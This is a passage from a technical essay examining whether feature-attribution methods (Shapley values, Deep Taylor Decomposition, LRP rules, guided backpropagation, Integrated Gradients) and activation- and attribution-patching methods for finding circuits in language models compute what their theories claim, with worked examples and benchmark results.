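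People who agree that the goal is to explain the program can still disagree about whether its behaviour on impossible inputs needs explaining. The answer depends on whether the features could ever differ in use. If x₁ and x₂ come from two sensors and one could fail, or if an applicant could lie about one of them, then 11x₁ − 10x₂ is a much more dangerous model than x₁, and the marginal scores of 5.5 and −5 are a useful warning. If the features are two encodings of the same number and can never differ, the two models are interchangeable in practice, and a score that separates them reflects only how someone wrote the function.

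A user can often find out whether the choice matters by computing both kinds of score. If they differ, the user can check whether the combined inputs created by marginal removal could plausibly occur. If so, marginal removal is the better guide to the program; otherwise, its scores need independent support. Answering questions about changes in a person's circumstances still requires a causal graph.

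An audit for sex discrimination may need more than one kind of removal. A marginal score of zero shows that the program doesn't respond to the recorded sex, but the program could be inferring sex from other features. A large conditional score shows that sex helps predict the output, but so it would for a program that used only working hours, if men and women worked different hours. Frye, Rowat and Feige discuss a definition of unfairness that allows sex to influence a decision only through features judged legitimate. The auditor has to decide which features those are before using any of the four value functions to test for unfairness.

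## Do the algorithms compute what their justification describes?

Shapley values are exactly defined once someone has decided how to remove features, but the software may compute something else. For any attribution method, the theory can be mathematically correct and still not describe the scores a user sees.

Deep Taylor Decomposition, which expands a network one neuron at a time, is the best-studied case. Sixt and Landgraf checked whether its rules meet the conditions that make a Taylor expansion valid.

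### Root points in the wrong region

A ReLU network is linear only within regions where the same neurons are active, so a root point should be in the same region as the input or on its border. If it is elsewhere, the expansion can be badly wrong.

For example, the model max(0, x − 1) outputs 2 at the input 3. The valid root point is at the border of the flat region, x = 1, and an expansion around it gives the correct score of 2. The output is also 0 at the origin, but the origin lies inside the flat region, and an expansion around it gives a score of 0 with the slope at the origin and 3 with the slope at the input. Sixt and Landgraf use a similar example to show that zero or negative biases don't guarantee that the origin is a valid root, although they were supposed to.

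Deeper in a network, the derivation treats a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant. This holds only while no neuron in the layers above switches on or off, and moving from the actual activations to a root point can switch many of them. When Montavon and colleagues derive a rule, they check that their search line contains a root and stays within the possible inputs, but not that the root is in the region where none of these neurons switch. Sixt and Landgraf also prove that a layer's relevance is never linear over a larger region than the network itself, so working layer by layer doesn't solve the problem.

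They tested this on a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs, random weights and no positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they calculated the root points and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same region must have equal gradients, so the gradients should have matched for every root. None of the four rules they tested (LRP-0, z⁺, w² and the γ rule, which favours positive contributions) achieved this. Under the γ rule, the gradients matched for only 38.7% of the roots. For 13.85%, the network's output at the root was the same as at the input, so comparing the two can't explain the output.

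The network was tiny and untrained, but one counterexample is enough to show that the rules don't guarantee valid roots, and deeper networks have more regions. The percentage only roughly measures how often the derivation holds, because points in different regions can have equal gradients by coincidence, and the test can also reject a harmless root. For example, max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1) outputs 3 at x = 2. Expanding the two neurons around their own roots, 0 and 1, gives exactly 2 + 1 = 3, even though the model's slope is 1 just above x = 0 and 2 at the input.

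### Fixed roots and moving roots

Even if every root is in the right region, the theory has a further problem. Suppose a user finds one root for each region and reuses it for every input there, which would save a lot of searching. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the whole layer-by-layer procedure then gives

Aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ(x) · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Montavon and colleagues wanted a method more stable than the gradient, but with fixed roots their procedure takes more steps and still returns gradient times input, with the root as the baseline.

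The root can also move with the activations, as it does under the z⁺ and w² rules. Suppose a neuron with activation a and root ã passes down a relevance of a − ã. If ã is fixed, this relevance rises by 1 when a rises by 1. If ã moves by r for every unit of a, it rises by 1 − r instead, and the layer below uses that slope to calculate its scores. The theory doesn't limit r, so a suitable choice of roots can produce practically any scores.

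Sixt and Landgraf conclude that a theory able to justify every explanation is insufficient. A derivation from Deep Taylor Decomposition is therefore no reason to prefer one rule to another, even among the handful that practitioners use. This doesn't show that the z⁺ rule is bad. Smooth activation functions would remove the borders between regions, but each layer would then add another order of derivative, and the behavior of long chains of such derivatives is unclear.

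### Why the heat maps for cat and dog look alike

Some of these rules also fail in a way that users can see. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) applied the z⁺ rule to the image classifier VGG-16 to produce heat maps for two classes, Persian cat and King Charles spaniel, on the same photograph. The two heat maps were almost identical.

The cause is repeated averaging. Under the z⁺ rule, every neuron divides its relevance among the neurons below in non-negative shares. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes down shares of 0.7 and 0.3, and the second passes down shares of 0.4 and 0.6. The explanation for one class starts with all the relevance on the first neuron, and the explanation for the other starts with all of it on the second.

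| Layers passed | Relevance for class A | Relevance for class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

Each layer shrinks the difference between the classes by 70%. Passing relevance through several layers means multiplying their matrices of shares, and the product approaches a rank-one matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single column. Such a matrix gives the same pattern whatever relevance it is applied to. Sixt and colleagues prove that long products of non-negative matrices converge in this way under mild conditions, and in their simulations the products converged exponentially fast.

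The class still affects the total, because the map for "cat" sums to the cat output and the map for "dog" to the dog output, so both can satisfy completeness. But people normally rescale heat maps before displaying them, which removes the one remaining difference. For the same reason, the map barely depends on the weights of the later layers. When Sixt and colleagues replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, the z⁺ map sometimes changed sign but kept its pattern.

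They also started from random relevance vectors at a given layer and measured how closely the resulting vectors aligned in lower layers. On VGG-16 and the deeper classifier ResNet-50, the vectors converged for every modified-backpropagation method they tested except DeepLIFT. Convergence is slower in convolutional layers because each neuron connects to only a small area of the layer below.

Negative shares can prevent the collapse. In the example, each layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the shares were (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), each layer would double the difference instead. The common LRP setting of α = 2 and β = 1 allows negative shares, but Sixt and colleagues found that it still converged. Large enough values of α and β avoided convergence but produced noisy maps.

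These findings seemed to be contradicted by a benchmark in which the z⁺ rule was particularly good at highlighting the object a question was about. The benchmark used a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network and compared 1,000 of its maps. The map changed when they changed the question, but it looked the same when they used the method to explain a wrong answer. The network combines the question with the image features before its final layers, so the question affects the activations that the z⁺ rule uses. A map can therefore highlight the right object without depending on the answer it is meant to explain.

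### How guided backpropagation redraws the picture

Guided backpropagation computes the gradient, except that it also sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU. The resulting maps show crisp outlines of objects, but randomizing the last layer's weights does not change them. Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel showed in 2018 that the method largely reconstructs the input image.

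A neuron in the first layer compares a patch of the image, x, with its filter wⱼ, a small pattern of weights. Without a bias, it is active when the two match, meaning that wⱼ·x is positive. The map for the patch is

Σⱼ rⱼ·wⱼ, summed over the active neurons

where rⱼ is the value that reaches neuron j from the layers above. In the ordinary gradient, the values rⱼ have both signs, so filters that resemble the patch partly cancel out. Guided backpropagation removes the negative values and leaves a positive sum of filters that all match the patch.

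With many random filters, this sum points towards the patch itself. If the weights are independent standard normal variables, then

E[ w · 1(w·x > 0) ] = x / (√(2π)·‖x‖)

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This result requires no training and no choice of class. Trained filters aren't random, so the reconstruction is only partial, but the bias towards the image remains. The argument for gradients as a measure of sensitivity doesn't carry over to guided backpropagation, because removing the negative values means that the scores are no longer slopes of the output.

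### The same predictions with different gradients

Even for the plain gradient, users have to choose which output to differentiate. A classifier usually calculates a number called a logit for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σₖ exp(fₖ)

Suraj Srinivas and François Fleuret pointed out that adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by exp(g(x)), so no probability changes. But every logit's gradient changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

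Suppose a two-class classifier has the logits x₁·x₂² and 0. At (1, 1), the first class has a probability of about 0.73 and its logit has the gradient (1, 2). Subtracting x₁·x₂² from both logits changes them to 0 and −x₁·x₂². The probabilities stay the same for every input, but the first logit is now constant, so its gradient is (0, 0). Its Integrated Gradients and Shapley values also become zero, as the null-feature axiom requires. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this because the first logit is now a different function.

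The difference between two logits doesn't have this problem, and neither does the logarithm of a probability. In both versions of the example, the gradient of log p₁ is about (0.27, 0.54). But using a difference of logits requires choosing a comparison class, and the gradient of log p₁ approaches zero as p₁ approaches 1.

The usual training loss depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine g. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore asked why logit gradients often look meaningful. They suggested that a classifier's logits also implicitly model what images of each class typically look like, and that this shapes the gradients. If so, a clear gradient map may show features typical of a class without showing what the classifier uses to tell classes apart.

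### Sampling errors and shortcuts

LIME and the usual Shapley software estimate their target quantities from samples, so running them twice on the same input can give different scores. If LIME weights all copies equally and uses many more copies than patches, the standard error of a patch's score is about

2s/√N

where N is the number of copies and s is the typical error of the linear model. Suppose that 50 patches have an average score of 0.02, with s equal to 0.2. With 1,000 copies, the standard error is about 0.013, large enough to reorder many of the patches from one run to the next. Halving it takes four times as many runs of the model. Limiting the number of non-zero scores adds more instability, because a small change can decide whether a patch appears in the explanation at all.

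Narrowing LIME's neighbourhood makes the problem worse. Its standard image software makes copies of the image and greys out each patch with probability one half. With 50 patches, the chance that a copy has five or fewer grey patches is about two in a billion. A user can give such copies nearly all the weight to get a more local explanation, but the sample will almost never contain one other than the original image.

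A different weakness of KernelSHAP is that checking completeness can't reveal its sampling errors, because the regression forces the scores to sum to the right total, however inaccurate they are individually. Integrated Gradients doesn't have this constraint, so its approximation errors can show up in the total. For example, approximating its integral for x₁·x₂² with ten steps, using the slope at the end of each, gives scores of (0.385, 0.77) instead of (1/3, 2/3). These sum to 1.155 instead of 1, so the user can tell that more steps are needed.

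Some errors don't shrink with more computation. TreeSHAP can calculate marginal Shapley values exactly from a set of background records, but it also has a faster mode that doesn't need them. When the tree tests an absent feature, this mode follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that took it.

Suppose the model is x₁·x₂ and both features are 0 or 1. In the training data, 40% of records are (1, 1), 40% are (0, 0), and the other two combinations make up 10% each. At the input (1, 1), marginal and conditional removal both give scores of (0.3, 0.3). The faster mode gives other results:

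| How the features are removed | v(x₁ only) | v(x₂ only) | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.3, 0.3) |
| Faster mode, tree tests x₁ first | 0.8 | 0.5 | (0.45, 0.15) |
| Faster mode, tree tests x₂ first | 0.5 | 0.8 | (0.15, 0.45) |

The two trees give the same output for every input, and the features are interchangeable in both the model and the data. Yet one feature's score is three times the other's, and which one scores higher depends on which the tree tests first. The faster mode has no sampling error because it computes its value function exactly, but that function is neither of the two that people usually cite to justify SHAP. The uniqueness theorem still applies to it, but symmetry in the game no longer guarantees equal scores for features that are interchangeable in the model.

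### Mixing rules

LRP's defenders can reply that LRP doesn't require the z⁺ rule in every layer. When LRP uses z⁺ only in the convolutional layers, and LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the fully connected layers above them, the maps do change with the class. This fits the explanation for the collapse, because the fully connected layers, which mix relevance most thoroughly, now have negative shares.

Sixt and Landgraf accept that this restores class sensitivity but argue that the maps remain insensitive to the later convolutional layers. The z⁺ rule still produces a nearly fixed pattern for each location in the last convolutional layer, and the layers above can only change each pattern's weight. If that layer is an 8 × 8 grid, the class can affect the map only by rescaling 64 patterns. Sixt and colleagues also found considerable convergence across locations in ResNet-50 with mixed rules. The combination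 is an improvement, but it came from practical experience with networks rather than from Deep Taylor Decomposition, which equally permits the rules that failed.

### Relevance propagation as a game

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) offers a new theory for the same methods. It builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network equals the value of a two-player game. The players move through the network from the output towards the input, one layer per round. This game is unrelated to Shapley values, because its players aren't features.

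At each neuron, the player whose turn it is can stop and receive nothing, or continue. If the player continues, play moves to a random neuron in the layer below, chosen with probability proportional to the size of its weight. A negative weight passes the turn to the opponent. When play reaches an input feature, the player whose turn it is wins that feature's value from the other player. The payoffs are multiplied by the total size of the weights along the way, and any biases are added to the payoff for continuing.

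For the neuron max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), play moves to x₁ with probability 2/3 and to x₂ with probability 1/3, and the multiplier is 3. The first player therefore expects

3 · (2/3 · 1 − 1/3 · 1) = 1

This is better than stopping, and it equals the neuron's output. The routes through x₁ have a total weight of 3 · 2/3 = 2. Those through x₂ have a weight of 1 but end on the opponent's turn, so they count as −1. The result is (2, −1), which is the gradient.

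In a second version, the players choose the next neuron themselves and get a bonus for being unpredictable. A temperature parameter sets the size of the bonus. At a temperature of 1, the best strategy is to choose each neuron with a probability proportional to its contribution. Weighting the supporting and opposing routes by α and β then gives exactly the scores of LRP's αβ rules. Deep Taylor Decomposition had justified these rules only when α is 1 and β is 0, and the game extends the justification to other values.

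It doesn't change the scores, however, so it can't prevent the collapse. In the paper's experiments, the researchers replaced a network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. The distribution of routes changed almost completely after the first layer was replaced, but the heat maps changed much less. In a vision transformer, an image classifier that uses attention instead of convolutions, the standard αβ map still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the original, ignoring its sign, after all the weights had been replaced, the highest value of any method tested. The routes contain information about the weights that is lost when the method adds the routes up into one score per pixel, so only someone who studies the routes themselves can use it.

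*Playing the Network Backward* describes its results as "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities". A network's architecture doesn't determine which game to play, which strategies to allow or how to weight the payoffs. For transformers, the theory also treats the attention pattern as fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended where it did.

### Does it matter which came first?

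LRP's rules existed before the game and, in several cases, before Deep Taylor Decomposition. A proof is just as valid if it comes later, but deriving an existing rule from a theory is weak evidence that the rule is good if a bad rule could have been derived the same way. This is a problem for Deep Taylor Decomposition, because its roots can be chosen to fit almost any scores. Fewer derivations are known for the game, but its rules also leave considerable freedom.

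Starting from a theory doesn't guarantee a good method either. Montavon and colleagues derived the w² rule and the rule for pixels from their theory, but both rules produce non-negative shares, so the convergence theorem applies to them too.

A later theory can gain more support by predicting something new. In the game, a lower temperature should concentrate relevance on the dominant routes. On the vision transformer, lowering it from 1 to 0.3 raised the score for relevance inside the object's outline from 0.461 to 0.723, with the other settings tuned for this purpose. After tuning on separate images, the new method scored 0.711 on the test images, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method. But it did worse than existing LRP rules in a test that removed the highest-scoring pixels and measured how far the output fell. The theory correctly predicted how the temperature would change the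 maps, but this doesn't show that the sharper maps are more faithful.

The convergence theorem also came after the methods it describes, but it passed a more demanding test. Sixt and colleagues argued that DeepLIFT avoids convergence because it lets positive and negative relevance influence each other between layers. This implied that a version keeping the two separate would converge like the other methods, and when they built one, it did. Deep Taylor Decomposition couldn't have been tested this way, because some choice of roots would have fitted either result.

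## Do better-founded methods do better in tests?

The convergence theorem correctly predicted how some heat maps would behave, but a heat map can change with the class being explained and still be wrong. To test whether scores are right, researchers need something to compare them with. Looking at a few heat maps isn't enough, because a strange map can come from a flawed model as well as a flawed method. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use automatic tests of explanations, and sorted the tests into 41 kinds.

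### Known answers, random weights and deleted features

In a ground-truth test, researchers know which features matter because they put them there. Frye and colleagues ran such a test with an outlier detector, and Lee and colleagues ran one with coloured digits. Both teams chose cases where the methods' target quantities differ, and in both tests the method whose rationale the team favoured did best.

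Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. If two features carry the same information, a network may rely on either, and a method that correctly identifies the one the network uses can fail the test. Writing the model by hand avoids this problem, but people still have to agree on what importance means, and they disagree even about a feature that only cancels noise. For x₁·x₂², a designer can safely say only that both features matter and an unused third feature doesn't. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients (IG), Shapley values and occlusion all pass that test, so it can't settle whether x₁ should get one half or one third of the credit.

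Researchers can run a randomisation test without knowing the correct scores. They replace the model's weights with random numbers, often one layer at a time starting from the output, and check whether the scores change. The only assumption, which is hard to dispute, is that scores should depend on what the model has learned. Guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule failed the test. But even a method that returned random numbers would pass it. And a map that stays partly the same doesn't always mean the method is faulty. Gradient times input gives a pixel with the value zero a score of zero whatever the weights are, so some of the resemblance comes from the input image.

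Deletion tests leave the model alone and change the input. For text, comprehensiveness is the fall in the output after removing the highest-scoring words, and sufficiency is the fall after removing all the others. A good ranking therefore has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, ran both tests on seven language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and six datasets. They compared older methods with AttnLRP, a version of relevance propagation for transformers (the usual architecture of language models), and with their own method, GIM, which changes how gradients pass backwards through a transformer. These are the results for two of the models on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions:

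| Method | Llama-3.1 8B, comprehensiveness | Llama-3.1 8B, sufficiency | Qwen-2.5 1.5B, comprehensiveness | Qwen-2.5 1.5B, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| IG | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| AttnLRP | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GIM | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Satisfying more axioms didn't guarantee better results. IG came well behind AttnLRP, even though IG always satisfies implementation invariance and relevance propagation can violate it. On the smaller Qwen model, IG's comprehensiveness was 0.03 or less on five of the six datasets. Scores that low may come from a poor baseline or an inaccurate estimate of the integral, so they don't show that the exact quantity is a bad guide. On the smaller Gemma model, where AttnLRP wasn't available, IG had the best comprehensiveness on three of the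 six datasets.

The axioms don't imply that IG should win a deletion test, though. The test defines importance as the joint effect of removing a group of features, and GIM is designed to estimate joint effects. Edin and colleagues also tuned one of GIM's settings on two of the six datasets. In the tests where SHAP and IG did little better than guessing, Bilodeau and colleagues instead defined importance as the effect of a small change to one feature.

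Deletion tests also use only the order of the scores, so they can't show whether the scores add up to the right total or whether one feature should get twice the score of another. For x₁·x₂², removing either feature brings the output to 0, so both rankings do equally well.

### Patching a language model's components

Researchers who study the inside of language models largely agree on what they want to estimate, so their methods are easier to compare. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a logit for every possible next token. Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from one position in the text to another, and an MLP block, which processes each position separately. An edge is a connection between two components, and a circuit is the set of components and edges responsible for a particular behaviour.

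Take a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom went out, Tom gave a drink to". The model should continue with "Ann", and researchers want to know which attention heads make it do so. Activation patching finds out as follows:

1. Run the model on the sentence and record a metric, such as the logit for "Ann" minus the logit for "Tom".
2. Run it on a replacement input, such as the same sentence with Ann giving the drink, and save every component's activation.
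3. Run it on the original sentence again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one and let the rest of the network recompute.
4. Record how much the metric changes.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, write the result for component n with the do-operator:

effect of n = M(x | do(n = n(x′))) − M(x)

Here M is the metric, x the original input, x′ the replacement, and n(x′) the component's activation on the replacement. Apart from the sign, this is an occlusion score whose baseline comes from another input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a benchmark for such methods, gives a common argument for this choice of baseline, which is that the component only takes values it would really take on some input. The combination of activations is still artificial, because one head behaves as if Ann had given the drink and the others don't.

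Each component needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a first-order Taylor estimate. If a is the component's activation on the original input and a′ is its activation on the replacement, then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

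The method uses two forward runs to get the activations and one backward pass to get the gradients for every component. Its formula is gradient times input with the second input as the baseline, so Zhang and colleagues list the two methods together.

Suppose the output is x₁·x₂², where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two components. Both equal 1, and the replacement input sets each to 0. Activation patching gives each a score of −1, because replacing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0. Attribution patching gives −1 for x₁ but −2 for x₂, because it uses only the starting slope, which for x₂ is 2 but shrinks to 0 as x₂ falls to 0. Since attribution patching is an estimate of activation patching, the −2 is an error that anyone can measure, whereas for an input feature people could argue about whether 1 or 2 was the better score.

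### When the gradient estimate fails

Kramár and colleagues describe two ways an important component can get a score near zero. One is saturation, which also affects gradients with respect to inputs. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each position it can copy from, and a softmax turns the resulting attention scores into weights that sum to 1. If there are two positions and one has a score 6 higher than the other, its weight is 0.998, and the slope of the softmax at that point is only about 0.0025. If patching a key makes the two scores equal, the weight falls by about 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of 0.015.

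To fix this, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes.

The other problem is cancellation, which happens when a component affects the output directly and through later layers, with opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% reduces the estimated total to 0.01, a tenth of its true value. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the results. This finds more of the hidden components, but it no longer estimates the total effect, so a component whose two effects really cancel would get a high score. To catch these false positives,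 they run exact patching on the highest-ranked components.

In tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any alternative, and the corrected version did better still. On Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention came from recalculating the softmax.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding the next term of the Taylor series. With δ = a′ − a and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the error of attribution patching is

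½ · δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

For x₂ in the example, the extra term is ½ · 2 · 1 = 1, which turns −2 into the correct −1. Computing this term takes one more backward pass. H describes the curvature of the whole network beyond the component. Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function differed from H by a factor of 2 to 66 and hardly correlated with it. When they used only the activation function's curvature for the correction, the errors exceeded 750%, which was worse than with no correction.

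One second-order step can overshoot when the replacement activation is far from the original, so they also divide the change into several steps. The table gives the average error for the five most important attention heads, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with Ann and Tom, and "facts" is the task of completing factual statements.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps | IG, ten steps | GIM |
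|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Gemma-2 2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow | 30.6 |

The five-step correction and IG give almost the same results because both approximate the true patching effect. In this experiment, IG moves one head at a time from its original activation to its replacement, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus, the exact integral equals that effect. For x₂, it is −1. If IG moved both components together, it would give −1/3 and −2/3, which sum to the total change but match neither patching effect. IG is therefore accurate here because it is a slower, more careful way of calculating an occlusion score, not because of its axioms.

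More steps should in principle reduce the error to zero, but on the Pythia task IG still had an error of about 18% with 35 steps. Some of the measured error probably comes from something other than the smooth curvature that both methods correct for.

On the GPT-2 names task, the one-step correction improved the estimates for some heads, but the rank correlation with the true effects across all heads was 0.57 with and without it. One head that detects repeated names ranked 7th by its true effect, 27th by attribution patching and 12th after the correction. Someone who kept only the top 20 heads would have missed it without the correction.

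### From single components to circuits

Researchers usually want scores for components so that they can find a circuit. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues tests this directly. For each of ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it, they keep the highest-scoring edges and patch everything else with activations from the replacement input. They then calculate

faithfulness = (M(circuit) − M(nothing kept)) / (M(full model) − M(nothing kept))

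A value of 1 means that the circuit favours the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. The benchmark summarises the ten values with two scores: CPR, the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size (higher is better), and CMD, the area between that curve and 1 (lower is better). A method does well on CPR by finding components that help with the task, and on CMD by reproducing what the model does, including the effects of any components that make it worse.

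The tasks include the names task, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. The average CPR, including the results that Edin and colleagues added, was 0.27 for a random ranking, 0.93 for attribution patching, 1.56 for its IG version and 2.13 for GIM. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that the IG version multiplies each activation difference by the gradient averaged over several points between the two inputs. The IG version moves all the components together, which takes much less compute than following each head separately.

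GIM did best of these methods at finding circuits, although Zhang and Wang found that on 12 of 13 tasks it was worse than plain attribution patching at estimating the effects of single heads. The circuit-finding benchmark patches thousands of edges at once, and their combined effect can be far from the sum of their separate effects.

Edin and colleagues trace part of the difference to the softmax. Suppose a head gives three positions attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the information to copy from them is 1, 1 and 0. Suppressing the first position's attention score moves its weight to the second, which supplies the same information, so the output stays at 1. Suppressing the second alone also changes nothing, but suppressing both reduces the output to 0. They call this attention self-repair. It has the structure of min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1), where occlusion and gradients both give zeros.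 The gradient of an output z with respect to attention score aⱼ shows why:

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ · (gⱼ − gₖ)

Here sₖ is the attention weight of position k, and gₖ is the output's slope with respect to that weight. If all the positions with sizeable weights are equally useful, every difference gⱼ − gₖ between them is zero, and so is the gradient.

GIM makes three changes to the backward pass. It flattens the attention weights so that less useful positions enter the sum and the gradient does not vanish. It treats the factor that normalises each layer's activations as a constant, because otherwise the remaining components partly compensate for a missing one. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. For example, if the input is 3 and the network multiplies 3·4 by 3·5, the result is 180, but gradient times input gives 360 without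 the halving.

The last two changes have precedents in relevance propagation for transformers, and they contributed most to GIM's results. On BoolQ with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, GIM's comprehensiveness was 0.69. It fell to 0.36 without the constant normalisation and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the softmax change, which is the one the gradient formula justifies. The softmax change helped more in some other cases. Edin and colleagues say they developed it empirically, by looking for techniques that approximated joint removal and gave faithful explanations, and they call for a better theory of why each change works.

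*RelP* (2025) applies relevance propagation to patching more directly. It keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with the coefficient that relevance propagation would pass back to the component. This takes one backward pass, whereas IG needs several. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) adapts the benchmark's IG baselines to use RelP and changes nothing else in the procedure. The case for using relevance propagation in language models therefore depends mainly on how well it approximates patching. This is a more demanding standard than Deep Taylor Decomposition, which could justify almost any scores.

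### The exact effect against a known circuit

If activation patching is the right target, exact patching should beat its approximations. Mueller and colleagues checked this on InterpBench, a model they trained to follow a known circuit for the names task. They measured how often an edge in the circuit ranked above an edge outside it. Attribution patching scored 0.73 and the best IG version 0.81, but exact patching scored 0.28. The random ranking scored 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so the test is noisy, but noise of that size doesn't explain the gap.

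Exact patching also did poorly on one of the real models, Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Its CMD on the names task was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for IG, although it was the best method on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and single-edge effects may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many edges.

Zhang and Wang's later results favour the first explanation for Qwen. Their five-step correction also estimates single-edge effects, and it had a CMD of 0.018 on the same task. It beat attribution patching and IG on both measures in five of the six settings. This suggests that single-edge effects are at least of some use for finding circuits, since a close approximation to them does so well. The second explanation probably still accounts for some of GIM's advantage.

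### Learning the ranking

The method that leads the benchmark, from *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), learns its scores by gradient descent instead of estimating effects. Each training step picks a circuit size k at random and uses the current scores to build a smooth mask, with values between 0 and 1 that sum to k. It blends each component's activation with a replacement, in proportions set by the mask, then adjusts the scores to keep the model's original answer ahead. Because k varies between steps, the same ranking has to work for circuits of all sizes.

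On the benchmark's private test set, this method scored 5.6 on average and the runner-up scored 1.95. This strongly supports optimisation as a way to find circuits that score well on the benchmark, since the training goal and the test are nearly the same. Both replace the components outside the circuit and measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer. The ranking also transferred between related tasks, such as subtraction and addition, so the method did more than fit its training examples.

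A CPR of 5.6, however, means that circuits of different sizes favour the correct answer, on average, several times as strongly as the full model does, so they do the task well without reproducing the model. Arora and colleagues point out this weakness. They add that CPR depends mainly on large circuits, and that even a random ranking gets about 0.25 because the largest circuit contains everything. Their alternative measure gives small circuits more weight and counts how often the circuit prefers the right answer. On that measure, their method was better than IG or close behind it, depending on the kind of component.

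If the method's training starts from equal scores and stops after one step of ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores are those of IG, apart from a constant shift, a change of scale and a different weighting of the points along the path. The benchmark therefore measures how much the later training steps can improve on IG.

Arora and colleagues note that Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem doesn't apply to their own method, because its scores are neither complete nor linear. They regard the method as an example of optimising directly for a stated task, as Bilodeau and colleagues called for. This is fair, but the task is now to rank components over a whole dataset, so the learned scores can't explain why the model gave a particular answer to one prompt.

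### The choice of replacement input

Every result in this field depends on the replacement input, which Mueller and colleagues say largely defines the task. If the replacement swaps Ann and Tom, patching finds the components that distinguish the giver from the receiver. If it puts a random name in place of Ann, patching finds the components that make the model more likely to output Ann than that name. An attention head can be essential to one of these abilities and irrelevant to the other, just as a feature's IG score can change with the baseline.

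Good pairs are easy to write for templated sentences, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) says they are much harder to construct for natural text or multi-step behaviour. The benchmark's tasks are therefore most informative about situations where patching is easiest.

Using zeros or average activations instead avoids the need for pairs, but it causes a problem that Apollo Research has not solved. A layer's average output usually differs from its output when its inputs are at their averages, so if each layer's baseline is its own average, the scores don't add up from one layer to the next. Activations from a single replacement input don't have this problem, because each layer's activations are exactly what it computes from those of the layer below. In the benchmark, circuits found with paired inputs also beat those found with averages, but Mueller and colleagues expected this because they evaluated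 all the circuits with paired inputs.

Backup components are another limit. In 2024, Mueller lacked evidence of simultaneous redundancy in language models, which Edin and colleagues have since supplied. They found attention self-repair in every input they examined, with an average of 65 to 1,200 instances per input, depending on the model and dataset. The exact counts depend on their chosen thresholds, but they confirmed that suppressing two such attention scores together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Patching one score at a time therefore underestimates both, and a method that matches activation patching perfectly can reproduce its errors.

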